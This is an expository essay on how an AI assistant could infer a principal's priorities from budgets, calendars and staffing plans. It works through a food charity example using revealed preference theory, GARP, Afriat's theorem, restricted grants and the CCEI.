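# Inferring a principal's priorities from how they divide scarce resources

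## What a budget, a calendar or a staffing plan can show

People and organizations rarely have enough money, time or staff for everything they would like to do, so they allocate what they have among competing uses, as in a household budget, a week's calendar or a staffing plan. Observers have long treated these allocations as evidence of what the person making them cares about. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on His Budget for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Joe Biden credits his father with one version of a common saying to this effect: "Show me your budget. I will tell you what you value." Popik, in *Show me your checkbook and I'll tell you your values*, traces a version about checkbooks to 1964 and one that adds the calendar to 1990.

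Three days before the speech, the House Budget Committee (2023), then under Republican control, quoted the saying with approval and used it against Biden. People who disagree about most federal spending can accept the saying because it doesn't specify how to infer values from the figures. It is true when the spender could have divided the money differently, understood what each use would achieve, and chose the division instead of carrying it over from last year, but many budgets don't meet all three conditions.

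The question now matters in practice because AI assistants can often read the accounts and calendar of their principal, the person or organization they act for. Suppose a food charity has a budget of $1,000,000 and spends $600,000 on food distribution, $300,000 on job training and $100,000 on advocacy (campaigning for changes in the law). Its budget shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent. The director asks an assistant to draft next year's budget with $50,000 less in it and does not say where the cut should fall. That amount is half of the advocacy line but only about 8 percent of the food line. If a larger share simply means a higher priority, food comes first and advocacy last, so advocacy should take the cut. Whether the director would approve depends on what "first" and "last" mean.

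### Three meanings of "priority"

"Priority" can mean the use with the largest share, the use that would get the next dollar, or the use the principal would least want to lose entirely. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and the same uses can rank differently under each.

The standard illustration is Adam Smith's observation that nothing is more useful than water, yet it will buy scarcely anything, while a diamond has hardly any use but will buy a great deal. Later economists explained this by considering the value of one more unit of each good. A person with plenty of water gains almost nothing from another glass, even though they would fare badly without any.

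Suppose a couple pays $400 a year for water and, in the year of their engagement, $3,000 for a diamond ring. Diamonds get the larger share of their spending that year, but water is still what they would least want to lose entirely, since they cannot live without it. They already have all the water they can use, so if they had one more dollar to spend on either, it would go toward a slightly better stone. A year later they buy no diamonds, and water has the larger share again, although they care about both as much as before.

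Equal shares can also mislead about priorities. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk described a farmer with five sacks of grain. One keeps him alive, one makes him strong enough to work, one feeds his animals, one becomes whisky and one feeds the pigeons. If he loses a sack, he stops feeding the pigeons rather than cutting each use by a fifth. Each use had one sack, so an observer could not have told from the shares the order in which he would give them up.

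At the charity, the three meanings could each refer to a different budget line. Food distribution has the largest share, and that is the only one of the three that the budget shows. The next dollar might go to job training, if the warehouse is full and the training course has a waiting list. Advocacy might be the line the board would least want to lose entirely, if two other food banks serve the same town and nobody else there campaigns on hunger.

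A carefully made budget may show very little about where another dollar would be most valued. Suppose the charity's board divided the million as well as it could by its own standards, and could move any dollar from one line to another. Then the last dollar in each line must be worth about the same to the board. If the last dollar of training were worth more than the last dollar of food, the board would have moved money from food to training until the difference disappeared. The last dollars can be worth the same even if one line gets 60 percent of the budget and another gets 10 percent. The effect of a larger change, such as a $50,000 cut, depends on how quickly each use loses value as its funding shrinks, and one year's shares don't show that.

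### Revealed and stated preference

Economists have a more careful version of the saying, called revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. According to Econlib, an online economics library, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better or worse off. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle in terms of bundles of goods. If someone chose bundle x when bundle y was also available, the choice reveals a preference for x over y. When someone buys x at prices p, y counts as available if it cost no more than x, or p·x ≥ p·y.

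Suppose a donor offers a charity $40,000 for either a refrigerated van or a second training class, each of which would use up the whole sum. If the board takes the van, we can infer only that it liked the van at least as much as the class. The choice does not show how much the board preferred the van, if at all, or why, or how the van would have compared with something the donor did not offer.

Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom, which says that someone who reveals a preference for x over y should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. If the same donor returns with the same offer and the board takes the class, no single strict ranking explains both decisions, and either the board's circumstances or its priorities changed. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices. Suppose the board picks the van over the class, the class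 over a poster campaign, and the poster campaign over the van. No two of these choices conflict directly, but together they form a loop, which no ranking can contain. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand recount, Houthakker showed that ruling out loops gives the strongest test of whether choices are consistent with maximizing some stable utility, a numerical score for how well each option satisfies the chooser. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that an observer could see every choice a consumer would make at every price. In 1967, Sydney Afriat adapted the test to a finite list of observations, which is all an assistant ever has. His version is now known as the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

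In the Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the economist Murray Rothbard made the stronger claim that people use their means, including time, money and labor, to reach their most preferred ends, so their actions demonstrate what they most value. This makes it true almost by definition that a budget shows priorities, but it also removes most of that idea's usefulness. If whatever the board did was by definition what it most wanted at that moment, then describing its priorities only restates the budget and doesn't help predict the next one.

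The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty. Choosing between two pieces of candy may express a simple liking, but choosing what to study depends on what the chooser believes will follow. Budgeting is much more like choosing what to study. The encyclopedia also reports the view that preferences are states of mind, which would mean that institutions have none. Even then, an institution's choices may follow a pattern that an observer can read as a ranking, and that pattern may be enough for an assistant drafting a budget.

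The alternative is to ask people what they want, in an interview, a survey or an instruction, and their answers are called stated preferences. Asking can cover options that nobody has yet had the chance to choose, which spending records cannot. In *LifeVal*, a paper from OpenAI, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,837 people in the United States to find out which everyday tasks they would most value handing to a digital assistant, because most of those tasks have no market price. Respondents imagined a perfect assistant that could do anything digital and nothing physical, and gave the most they would have paid over the year for its help with each activity. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers depend on how the question is framed and how well respondents can imagine such an assistant, and that there is no long record of behavior to support them.

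Neither people's statements about their priorities nor their allocations are always the better evidence. People misdescribe themselves, sometimes to look good, but they also know things about their reasons that a budget doesn't record. The charity's director may say that advocacy matters most and give it 10 percent of the money without contradiction, because the statement and the share may concern different meanings of "priority".

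### How money, time and staff differ as evidence

Some people think a calendar is a better guide to priorities than a budget. Batista (2016), in *Show Me Your Calendar and I'll Show You What You Value*, argues that what spending means depends on how much money a person has, whereas everyone gets the same number of hours in a day. This is partly right, since a $500 gift is a very different act for a rich donor than for a poor one. But people have different amounts of free time. A parent with two jobs may control only an hour of the day, while a retired person may control most of it. Batista grants that having or lacking money makes a substantial difference to how much time a person controls, which considerably weakens the case for the calendar.

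People can save money, so a single annual budget may not reveal their priorities. If the charity spends little on advocacy this year, it may be indifferent to advocacy, or it may be saving for a campaign in an election year. Only the reserves or a longer run of budgets would distinguish the two. Money is also easy to move, so if the board has recently reconsidered how it divides unrestricted funds, that division is fairly good evidence of what it wanted at the time. And because dollars are interchangeable, shares of a budget are at least meaningful to compare.

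The director cannot hold hours in reserve like money, but can use the same hour for two purposes. If the director spends a morning delivering food with a city councillor in the passenger seat, the morning goes to both food distribution and advocacy. Recording it only under "deliveries" understates advocacy, and counting it in full under both headings makes the total exceed the hours the director worked.

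The length of a calendar entry is also weak evidence of its importance. Yang and colleagues considered weighting activities by the time people spend on them but decided against it, because time spent is "often a poor proxy for value". Choosing health insurance takes an afternoon and can matter for years. Similarly, a one-hour board meeting about closing the training program may matter more than a month of routine deliveries. Sleep is a less direct example. It takes a third of the day and no digital assistant can do it for anyone, but that concerns the value of *help* with sleeping, not how much people value sleep.

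Staff time is hard to divide finely. If the charity had eight employees, each would be 12.5 percent of the workforce, so a board that wanted 10 percent of staff effort on advocacy would need a part-time or shared post. If it assigned one full-time employee instead, the gap between 10 and 12.5 percent would not be evidence of its priorities. Staffing is also slow to change. Hiring takes months, dismissal is costly and unpleasant, and a good job trainer may not make a good lobbyist. A staffing plan therefore tends to show what the organization wanted when it hired its staff, which may have been several years ago under a different director.

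Different work also uses the three resources in different proportions. Food distribution needs trucks, fuel and warehouse space, while advocacy mostly needs the director's time and reputation. If the charity gave advocacy a tenth of its money and half of its director's week, an assistant that had seen only the accounts would badly underestimate how much the charity prioritizes advocacy.

### Why an assistant would want the inference

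No director can write down everything that matters, so an assistant may have to look to the budget for what the instructions leave out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. A complete contract would say what to do in every possible situation, and such contracts are routinely impossible to write. The parties cannot foresee every situation, they do not want to pay for the thinking and drafting, and some of what they care about is hard to describe clearly. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) repeats the argument for language models.

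Ordinary requests leave out some of what people want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), which reports an experiment comparing written prompts with past choices as guides for an AI agent, describes a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) point out that someone who asks to have old documents deleted to free up space doesn't mean active projects or files with no backup. People leave things out even when they have the full list in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat, and they conveyed all of it only 34 percent of the time. A longer instruction doesn't always help. In *What Prompts Don't Say*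 (2025), models could often guess requirements that the prompt left out, though inconsistently, and putting every requirement into one prompt made their performance worse.

How an agent fails depends on which part of its instructions is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares AI agents given full instructions with agents given vague or incomplete ones. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, in part because some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0. An unstated priority is probably more like a missing constraint. The assistant at the charity has a clear goal, to remove $50,000, and can produce a tidy budget that meets it. If it cut the one program the board meant to protect, nothing in the budget would show the mistake.

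A record of past choices can fill part of the gap, and developers already test whether assistants can use one. *HippoCamp* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent must use calendar entries, reminder emails and earlier conflicts to work out how a user settles scheduling conflicts, and then plan accordingly. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a phone assistant searches the user's activity log for preferences the request leaves open, and asks only about those it cannot determine confidently.

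The charity's assistant has to take several steps to get from three budget lines to a defensible cut. It has to establish what the board was free to choose, test whether the board's choices over time fit any stable priorities, and estimate the trade-offs that the budget shares imply. It also has to separate what the board values from what the board thinks will work, check for the influence of habit and defaults, choose an assumption about mistakes and motives, and decide whose priorities the budget reflects. Then it can compare the record with what the director says and decide whether to make the cut or ask.

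## Establishing what the principal was free to choose

The charity's $600,000 for food is evidence of the board's priorities only if the board could have spent some of it on something else. An observer who is wrong about which alternatives were available can badly misread a choice.

Principals sometimes choose from fewer options than exist. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, studied the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance, meaning the part of a claim they would pay themselves. They knew which deductibles existed, but not which ones each household had heard about or considered. More than three in four households made choices that fit the model only if they had picked from a shorter list. Someone with a single option reveals nothing about their preferences by taking it. A board can have only one option even when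 no rule restricts it, if nobody put an alternative on the agenda.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) examined what happens when an AI system is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They then simulated people choosing routes across small grids with lava on some squares, and a robot that inferred what each person wanted from the route they took. In one case, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the worse route and thought that shorter, safer ones were available, so it concluded that the person wanted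 to take a long route through lava.

The charity's assistant could make the same mistake about a lease. Suppose only two landlords would rent the charity a warehouse, both buildings were expensive and far from town, and the board took the slightly cheaper one. If the assistant didn't know about the other offer and assumed the board could have rented anywhere, it would conclude that the board wanted to pay a lot for a remote building.

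Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many alternatives rather than too few, and checking the list with the person. Assuming too many can also cause errors, as it did with the peanuts, but a longer list is more likely to include the options the person rejected. Checking the list is the safer advice, because most of their experiments used randomly generated sets of routes in toy worlds.

### Writing down the opportunity set

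For a budget, the opportunity set consists of the total and the limits on how the principal could divide it. If the charity spends F on food, T on training and A on advocacy, its total funds give F + T + A ≤ $1,000,000. A food-only grant of $450,000 leaves at most $550,000 for everything else, so T + A ≤ $550,000. If the charity has signed a contract for $80,000 of classroom space, T ≥ $80,000. If the law caps its lobbying at $175,000, and all its advocacy counts as lobbying, A ≤ $175,000. Inverse optimization, a family of methods for estimating priorities from choices made under known limits, needs a list like this as input.

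Other limits rule out some amounts within the range. If each training class needs its own instructor and costs $75,000, the board can spend $225,000, $300,000 or $375,000 on training but nothing in between. Its choice of $300,000 then shows that it preferred four classes to three or five, but not that it wanted to spend exactly that much. If the charity could not hire a fifth instructor, the choice doesn't even show that the board preferred four classes to five.

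Prices belong on the list because the board presumably cares more about meals and trainees than about dollars. At $3 a meal, $600,000 buys 200,000 meals. If the price rises to $3.60, the same number of meals costs $720,000, and an observer who saw only the dollars might think the board had come to care more about food.

Even the total the charity spends is partly a choice, since it could have saved some money or tried to raise more. *Flypaper Nonprofits* (Thornton, 2014) cites research suggesting that nonprofits that receive grants may put less effort into fundraising.

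A limit binds if the principal would have chosen differently without it, and otherwise it is slack. The lobbying cap is probably slack, because the board stopped at $100,000 when it could have gone to $175,000. Restrictions on grants probably bind quite often. *Why restrict grants?* (2023), from the British Institute for Voluntary Action Research, cites a survey of 1,200 charities in which 88 percent named unrestricted funding as one of the most useful things funders can provide. Charities would have less reason to ask for unrestricted money if they already wanted to spend every grant as its funder required.

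### Reading a restricted grant

Suppose $450,000 of the charity's food money comes from a grant restricted to food, and the board adds $150,000 of its own. An observer could subtract the grant, since the board had no say in it, and look only at the $550,000 the board controlled. Food then gets 27 percent, training 55 percent and advocacy 18 percent, which would make training look like the top priority.

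That is a mistake, because the board knew about the grant when it decided what to add. It could have moved any of its own $150,000 from food to training, but it didn't. If the funder had lifted the restriction, the board could still have spent $600,000 on food and would have had no reason to change its mind. The restriction is slack, so an assistant can read the full $600,000 as the board's choice.

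The figure we get by subtracting also changes with the size of the grant, even if the board's priorities stay the same. Suppose the board always has $1,000,000 in total and always wants to spend $600,000 of it on food.

| Food-only grant | Own money the board adds to food | Food's share after subtracting the grant | Food's share of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 43% | 60% |
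| $450,000 | $150,000 | 27% | 60% |
| $550,000 | $50,000 | 11% | 60% |

*How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) gives the formal argument for a household on SNAP, the federal program that gives low-income Americans money for groceries only. A household with income y and benefits b that spends f on food has y − max(0, f − b) left for other things. If its best choice of f is larger than b, it has y + b − f left, the same as if the benefits were cash, so that f is also its best choice with cash. For the charity, y is $550,000, b is $450,000 and f is $600,000, which leaves $400,000 either way.

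The proof assumes that preferences are smooth and favor mixtures over extremes. That assumption doesn't fit a board that would have closed the food program and become a training college if the grant had been unrestricted. Such a board might not have wanted to move just a few thousand dollars between lines, so its $150,000 contribution would not reveal that it wanted the larger change.

Now suppose the grant covers all $600,000 and the board adds nothing. The board might have wanted to spend exactly $600,000 on food, or $200,000, or nothing, and the budget would look the same in each case. It shows only that one more dollar for food was worth no more to the board than a dollar spent elsewhere, because otherwise the board would have added one. The budget still shows that the last dollar for training was worth about the same to the board as the last dollar for advocacy, because the board could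 move money freely between the two.

With the smaller grant, the director could take the whole $50,000 cut from the charity's own food money. With the larger one, cutting food frees no money for anything else, so the cut has to come from training, advocacy or both.

With the larger grant, the assistant should report the inequality without turning it into a ranking, though language models may tend to rank anyway. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) reports that four models from 2025 did much worse on questions about preferences when the stated facts could not settle the answer. When they compared two bundles and neither was better item for item, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked single item, even if it held one item and the other held twenty. They seldom mentioned that they had made an assumption.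 Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped, but one model then chose it on some questions that the facts did settle.

It can also be unclear whether a gift is restricted at all. GiveWell (2009), which recommends charities to donors, described a tuberculosis partnership that took donations through the UN Foundation and asked donors to earmark them for it. Those gifts were restricted for the foundation but unrestricted for the partnership, so an assistant would have to know which of the two it was working for.

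### When subtracting the grant is right

Some funders forbid a recipient to cut its own contribution. Suppose the charity had $550,000 last year and freely put $150,000 of it into food. A government then offers another $450,000 for food, on condition that the charity keeps up its $150,000. Food spending rises to $600,000, but the board can't lower it without breaking the terms. The board last chose freely when it put $150,000 of its $550,000 into food, so subtracting the grant gives the right figure for what it chose to spend on food, at least for a budget of that size.

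The argument against subtracting also assumes that the board treats grant money and its own money as interchangeable, or fungible. *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government* (Bird and Smart, 2009) describes the textbook view that earmarks on government grants tend to have small effects because money is fungible, but much of the evidence is against this view. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) reviews studies of how local governments respond to an extra dollar. When a resident's income rises by a dollar, local public spending rises by 2 to 5 cents. When the government receives an extra dollar in grants, its spending usually rises by between 30 cents and the full dollar, although it could have passed the money on as lower taxes. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money sticks with the government that receives it.

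One possible explanation is that researchers mistook matching grants for fixed sums. A matching grant lowers the price of a service, and it could be hard to see in the charity's figures. If a funder gives $3 for every $1 the charity puts into food, the board's $150,000 also brings in $450,000. Each dollar the board spends therefore buys $4 of food distribution. If the board stopped at $150,000 without reaching any cap on the match, it valued the last $4 of food distribution about as much as the last $1 of training. It therefore valued the last dollar of food distribution only about a quarter as much as the last dollar of training.

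Inman finds that the effect survives when researchers classify grants correctly. He thinks politics explains it best, because voters cannot fully control how officials spend. He also discusses models in which grants go to the governments that most value the service. If those models are right, some of the extra spending reflects priorities the governments already had. The same could be true of the charity, which presumably applied for its food grant. If it could have applied just as easily for a training grant of the same size, its application is evidence that it cares about food.

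Hastings and Shapiro tested the argument for fungibility, and the households in their data did not behave as it predicts. They used purchase records from 2006 to 2012 for nearly half a million regular customers of a large grocery chain. After households joined SNAP, their spending on eligible food rose by 50 to 60 cents for each dollar of benefits, whereas an extra dollar of cash would have raised it by 10 cents at most. The pattern held even for households that had already spent more on food than they received in benefits, and so could have followed the groceries-only rule without buying more food. Hastings and Shapiro attribute this to mental accounting, which means treating money differently according to its source or purpose. People they interviewed at a food pantry often had different plans for extra benefits and extra cash.

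A charity's board may be more careful than a household at the checkout, but local governments also have accountants, so we can't assume that a careful board treats a grant as interchangeable with its other money. If the board divided its own $550,000 as if the grant didn't exist, 27 percent is the better estimate of how much it favors food. If it treated all the money as interchangeable, the better estimate is 60 percent. Food ranks ahead of training at 60 percent and behind it at 27 percent, so even the order of the charity's two largest programs depends on how the board thinks about the grant.

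The most useful evidence would be a year in which the grant changed. *Cost effectiveness of restricted donations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple model of a charity that shifts its unrestricted money to offset a restricted gift. If the model applies and the charity wants to keep food at 60 percent of its spending, a new $100,000 gift for food should lead it to move $40,000 of its own money out of food, for a net rise of $60,000. If food spending rises by the full $100,000, the charity has not offset the gift. A single year may be too short a test. Inman cites a study of federal aid to schools in which each extra dollar of aid raised school spending by a full dollar in the first year, but the effect was gone after three years.

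### Time the principal does not control

The classic economic account of how people divide their time is Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*. Becker treated a household as a small factory that combines goods and hours to produce what it wants. To see a play, for example, someone needs a ticket and a free evening. The household can't spend more than its income or use more hours than it has, but its members can turn time into money by working longer. Becker therefore combined the two limits into one:

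Σ pᵢxᵢ + w Σ Tᵢ = V + wT

Here pᵢxᵢ is what the household spends on goods for activity i, Tᵢ is the time it spends on that activity outside paid work, w is the hourly wage, V is income from other sources and T is all the time available. The right-hand side is what the household would have if it worked every hour. The left-hand side includes forgone earnings in the cost of each activity. A three-hour play with a $60 ticket costs $120 in total for someone who could have earned $20 an hour, and $210 for someone who could have earned $50. A better-paid person who sees fewer plays may like the theater just as much.

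This works only if people can choose how long they work, and many can't. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024) used payroll records from Washington State and workers' voluntary job moves to infer which employers workers preferred. Workers had little say over their hours at a given employer, and their hours differed from what they would have chosen by about 15 percent on average. Most wanted more hours. Workers in their prime years would have accepted an extra hour for only 50 to 60 percent of their wage, so an assistant that valued their free time at the full wage would overstate its value by nearly a factor of two. The records covered only paid hours, not unpaid overtime.

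Whether fixed hours count as a limit depends on who the principal is. Albinowski and Franaszek (2024), in *Minimum Hours Constraints*, distinguish hours rules that come from the nature of the work from those based on norms and organizational culture, which an employer could perhaps relax without losing productivity. An employee has to accept both kinds, but if the principal is the employer, a rule that exists only by custom is closer to a choice.

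An assistant can read the director's calendar much as it reads the grant. Suppose a funder requires the director to spend at least six hours a week visiting food sites. If the director spends 15 hours on food, the requirement didn't limit the choice, so all 15 hours are evidence of the director's priorities. If the director spends exactly six, the assistant learns only that a seventh hour seemed worth no more than an hour spent on something else. Meetings that other people call show little about the director's priorities, unless the director could have declined them.

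### What ledgers and calendars leave out

A correct list of limits is of little use if the record is wrong about where the money and time went. Suppose the charity's accountant books the director's whole $120,000 salary under food distribution, because that is the largest program, but the director spends half the week on advocacy. Moving $60,000 to advocacy corrects the record. Food falls by 10 percent, to $540,000, while advocacy rises by 60 percent, to $160,000. An error of a given size distorts the smallest budget line most in percentage terms, and that line's priority is often the one in doubt.

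Some shared costs have no correct division. Becker assumes in a footnote that when one good or hour serves several activities, its cost can be "fully and uniquely allocated" among them. Accountants also have to divide shared costs such as rent and salaries, usually by a rule such as floor area. The split reflects that rule and may have little to do with what the board wanted from the building.

Budgets also leave out unpaid work. If 40 volunteers each give the charity three hours a week for 50 weeks, they contribute 6,000 hours, about as much as three full-time employees. People put meetings on their calendars because they have to coordinate with others, but they often don't schedule the work they do alone. A director who spends 20 hours writing testimony for the state legislature may have an almost empty calendar that week, even if the testimony is the most important work of the month. An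 assistant could mistake those hours for free time.

The record may also cover only one of several places where the principal spends money. Hastings and Shapiro studied purchases at one grocery chain, so a household that switched stores after joining SNAP would have seemed to change its diet. They used survey data and purchase records from other stores to check that joining had little to do with where people shopped. An assistant that can read one bank account should likewise find out whether there are others.

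Even an accurate entry may not show what a purchase was for. A payment to a printer could be for food labels, training manuals or campaign leaflets. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, describe a system that interprets purchases so that a major Japanese bank can profile tens of millions of customers for marketing. Having a language model read each customer's history would have been expensive, so the system first finds about 50,000 transaction patterns that many customers share. The model interprets each pattern once. It suggests what kind of person makes such a payment and estimates what share of the people who make it fit that description. Every customer with the same pattern then gets the same description.

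At the bank, a pattern consists of the other party's name and the direction of the payment. Someone who pays a music school is probably a student or a parent, while someone the school pays is probably a teacher. The system skips names it can't match to a single business, leaving 82.6 percent of transactions.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested its accuracy on public data instead, using the Amazon purchases of several thousand Americans who had also answered a survey about their lives. Their score is the chance that the system ranks a random person who has an attribute above a random person who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The score averaged 0.611 over ten attributes, the same as when the model read each person's full purchase history. The system detected a recent pregnancy (0.780) or a new child (0.743) fairly well, but it could not reliably detect a lost job (0.517) or a divorce (0.565).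 A stronger model might do better than the mid-sized one they used, though a job loss may leave few traces in an Amazon account. The attributes were also facts about people's lives, which should be easier to infer from purchases than their priorities.

One of their examples shows how easily such a reading could go wrong. The system inferred from a baby registry purchase that a close friend or relative of the buyer had recently had a child. That is sensible because people usually buy from a registry for someone else, but a system that looked only at the product would have mistaken the buyer for a parent. The charity's assistant has one principal instead of tens of millions, so it can read the invoice or ask.

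### What to find out first

The assistant needs the facts below before it infers priorities from the charity's budget or calendar. If it can't find one, it should ask for it or say which readings of the budget remain possible without it.

- How much money the board had in total, and whether it could have saved some or raised more.
- What a meal, a training place or a campaign cost at the time, and whether any funder matched the charity's own spending.
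- The terms of each restricted grant, including any duty to keep up the charity's own contribution, and how much the charity added beyond what the terms required.
- What leases, contracts and laws had already committed or forbidden, and until when.
- Which programs can grow or shrink only in large steps, and whether the charity could have hired the staff to expand them.
- Which alternatives the board actually discussed, and whether it reconsidered the division this year or carried over last year's.
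- Which of the director's hours and meetings other people fixed.
- How the accountant divides shared costs, and what the purchases with unclear names were for.
- What is missing from the record, such as volunteers' time, unscheduled work and other bank accounts.

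## Testing whether the choices fit any stable priorities

Once the assistant knows what the board could have chosen in several years, it can check whether any one set of stable priorities would explain all the choices. If none would, the assistant has no good reason to pool the years into a single estimate. It can run this check using only prices, quantities and the assumption that the board would rather have more of each program than less, without taking a view on what a food charity ought to value.

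### Looking for a loop

Suppose the board has $100,000 a year to divide between pallets of food parcels and places on a training course. In year one a pallet costs $1,000 and a place costs $2,000. In year two the prices are swapped. The board buys 20 pallets and 40 places in year one, written (20, 40), and (40, 20) in year two. Each purchase uses the whole $100,000.

| Bundle | Cost at year-one prices | Cost at year-two prices |
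|---|---|---|
| (20, 40), bought in year one | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| (40, 20), bought in year two | $80,000 | $100,000 |

In year one the board could have bought (40, 20) and had $20,000 left for more of both. It bought (20, 40), so it must have strictly preferred (20, 40). In year two it bought (40, 20) when it could have bought (20, 40) with $20,000 left over, which implies the opposite preference. No stable ranking fits both choices, because it would have to put each bundle above the other.

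GARP rules out loops of this kind, whatever their length. If p_t is the prices in year t and x_t is the bundle the board bought, then x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s when p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, and strictly so when x_s would have cost less. If a chain of such comparisons leads from x_t to x_s, then x_t is revealed preferred to x_s. GARP requires that whenever x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, x_s is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to x_t (Crawford and Tian, 2026, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*). In other words, if a chain of choices leads from one bundle to another, the first must have cost at least as much as the second when the board bought the second.

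Suppose the board has $20,000 each year for one extra project. If there are only two goods, every violation includes a direct conflict between two years. The board's purchases can also form the longer loop of van, class and poster campaign described earlier when there are three.

| Year | Van | Class | Poster campaign | Board buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | Class |
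| Two | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | Campaign |
| Three | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | Van |

Each year the board passed over a cheaper project, and the three choices together complete the loop. An assistant that compared the years only in pairs would miss the loop, so it should follow the chains:

1. For each year, write down the prices, the quantities bought and the total spent.
2. Work out what each year's bundle would have cost at every other year's prices.
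3. Draw an arrow from year t to year s if the board could have afforded year s's bundle in year t. Mark the arrow as strict if there would have been money left over.
4. Follow the arrows. If a path returns to its starting point and at least one arrow on it is strict, the choices violate GARP.

A computer can run this test quickly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a standard algorithm that checks N choices in a number of steps that grows with N cubed, so ten yearly choices take roughly a thousand steps.

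A loop doesn't prove that the board changed its mind. Suppose $80,000 of the year-one money came from a grant restricted to training. The board then had to buy at least 40 places, so (40, 20) wasn't available in year one, which removes one of the two arrows and therefore the violation. A factory closure that put half the town out of work could also explain a loop, because a training place would do more good after the closure. So could an election that changed the majority on the board. The assistant should look for missing limits and changed circumstances before it concludes that the board has no stable priorities.

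### Afriat's theorem

If the choices contain no loop, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some stable priorities fit all of them. For any finite list of prices and choices, the following statements are either all true or all false:

- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers U_t and λ_t, one pair for each year and with every λ_t above zero, such that U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of years.
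- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function by which each year's choice was at least as good as anything else the board could have afforded that year.

In the second statement, U_t is a score for the bundle the board bought in year t, and λ_t is how much an extra dollar would have added to the score that year. Under the inequality, if x_s would have cost $10,000 more than x_t in year t, its score can exceed x_t's by at most 10,000λ_t. If x_s would have cost less, its score must be lower, because otherwise the board should have bought it and saved the difference.

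The two-year example shows why a loop leaves no solution. With money in thousands, the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 20λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 20λ₁. Together they require each bundle to score lower than the other, which is impossible.

Now suppose the board had bought (60, 20) in year one and (20, 60) in year two. Each bundle would have cost $140,000 in the other year, so the board couldn't have afforded either one when it bought the other. There are no arrows, and the choices pass. The inequalities become U₁ ≤ U₂ + 40λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ + 40λ₁. If we set both λs to 1, we can score the first bundle 30 and the second 0, or the reverse. The choices fit stable priorities, but we can't tell from them which bundle the board prefers.

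For this reason, Krishnamurthy recommends reporting the whole set of utility functions that fit the choices instead of picking one. Krishnamurthy also notes that if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of choices, a concave one does too. Concavity means, roughly, that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. An assistant therefore can't cite a pass as evidence that the board likes a balanced budget, because a concave function would fit the choices even if the board preferred extremes.

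### Scoring a failure

GARP is a yes-or-no condition, and people who make many choices usually violate it at least once. The CCEI, which Afriat also introduced, is the most common measure of how severe the violations are. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same factor e, between 0 and 1, before drawing the arrows. Year t's bundle then counts as preferred to x_s only if p_t·x_s ≤ e × p_t·x_t. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains.

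When the board bought (20, 40) and (40, 20), each rejected bundle would have cost $80,000 out of a budget of $100,000. Both arrows remain strict until the budgets shrink to $80,000, so the CCEI is 0.80. A set of choices that satisfies GARP scores 1. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that a set that violates GARP can occasionally score 1 too, if one arrow in the loop depends on two bundles costing exactly the same. Shrinking the budgets by any amount removes that arrow.

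Researchers often describe a score of 0.80 as wasting 20 percent of the budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that money is wasted only if the chooser could have reached the same goal for less money, and no stable goal fits these choices. In one of Echenique's examples, adapted to the charity, the board buys (20, 40) in year one and (50, 0) in year two. The second bundle would have cost only $50,000 in year one, and the first would have cost $80,000 in year two. The CCEI is 0.80 because removing the weaker arrow is enough to break the loop. But if the board had bought each bundle in the other year, it would have paid $130,000 instead of $200,000, a saving of 35 percent.

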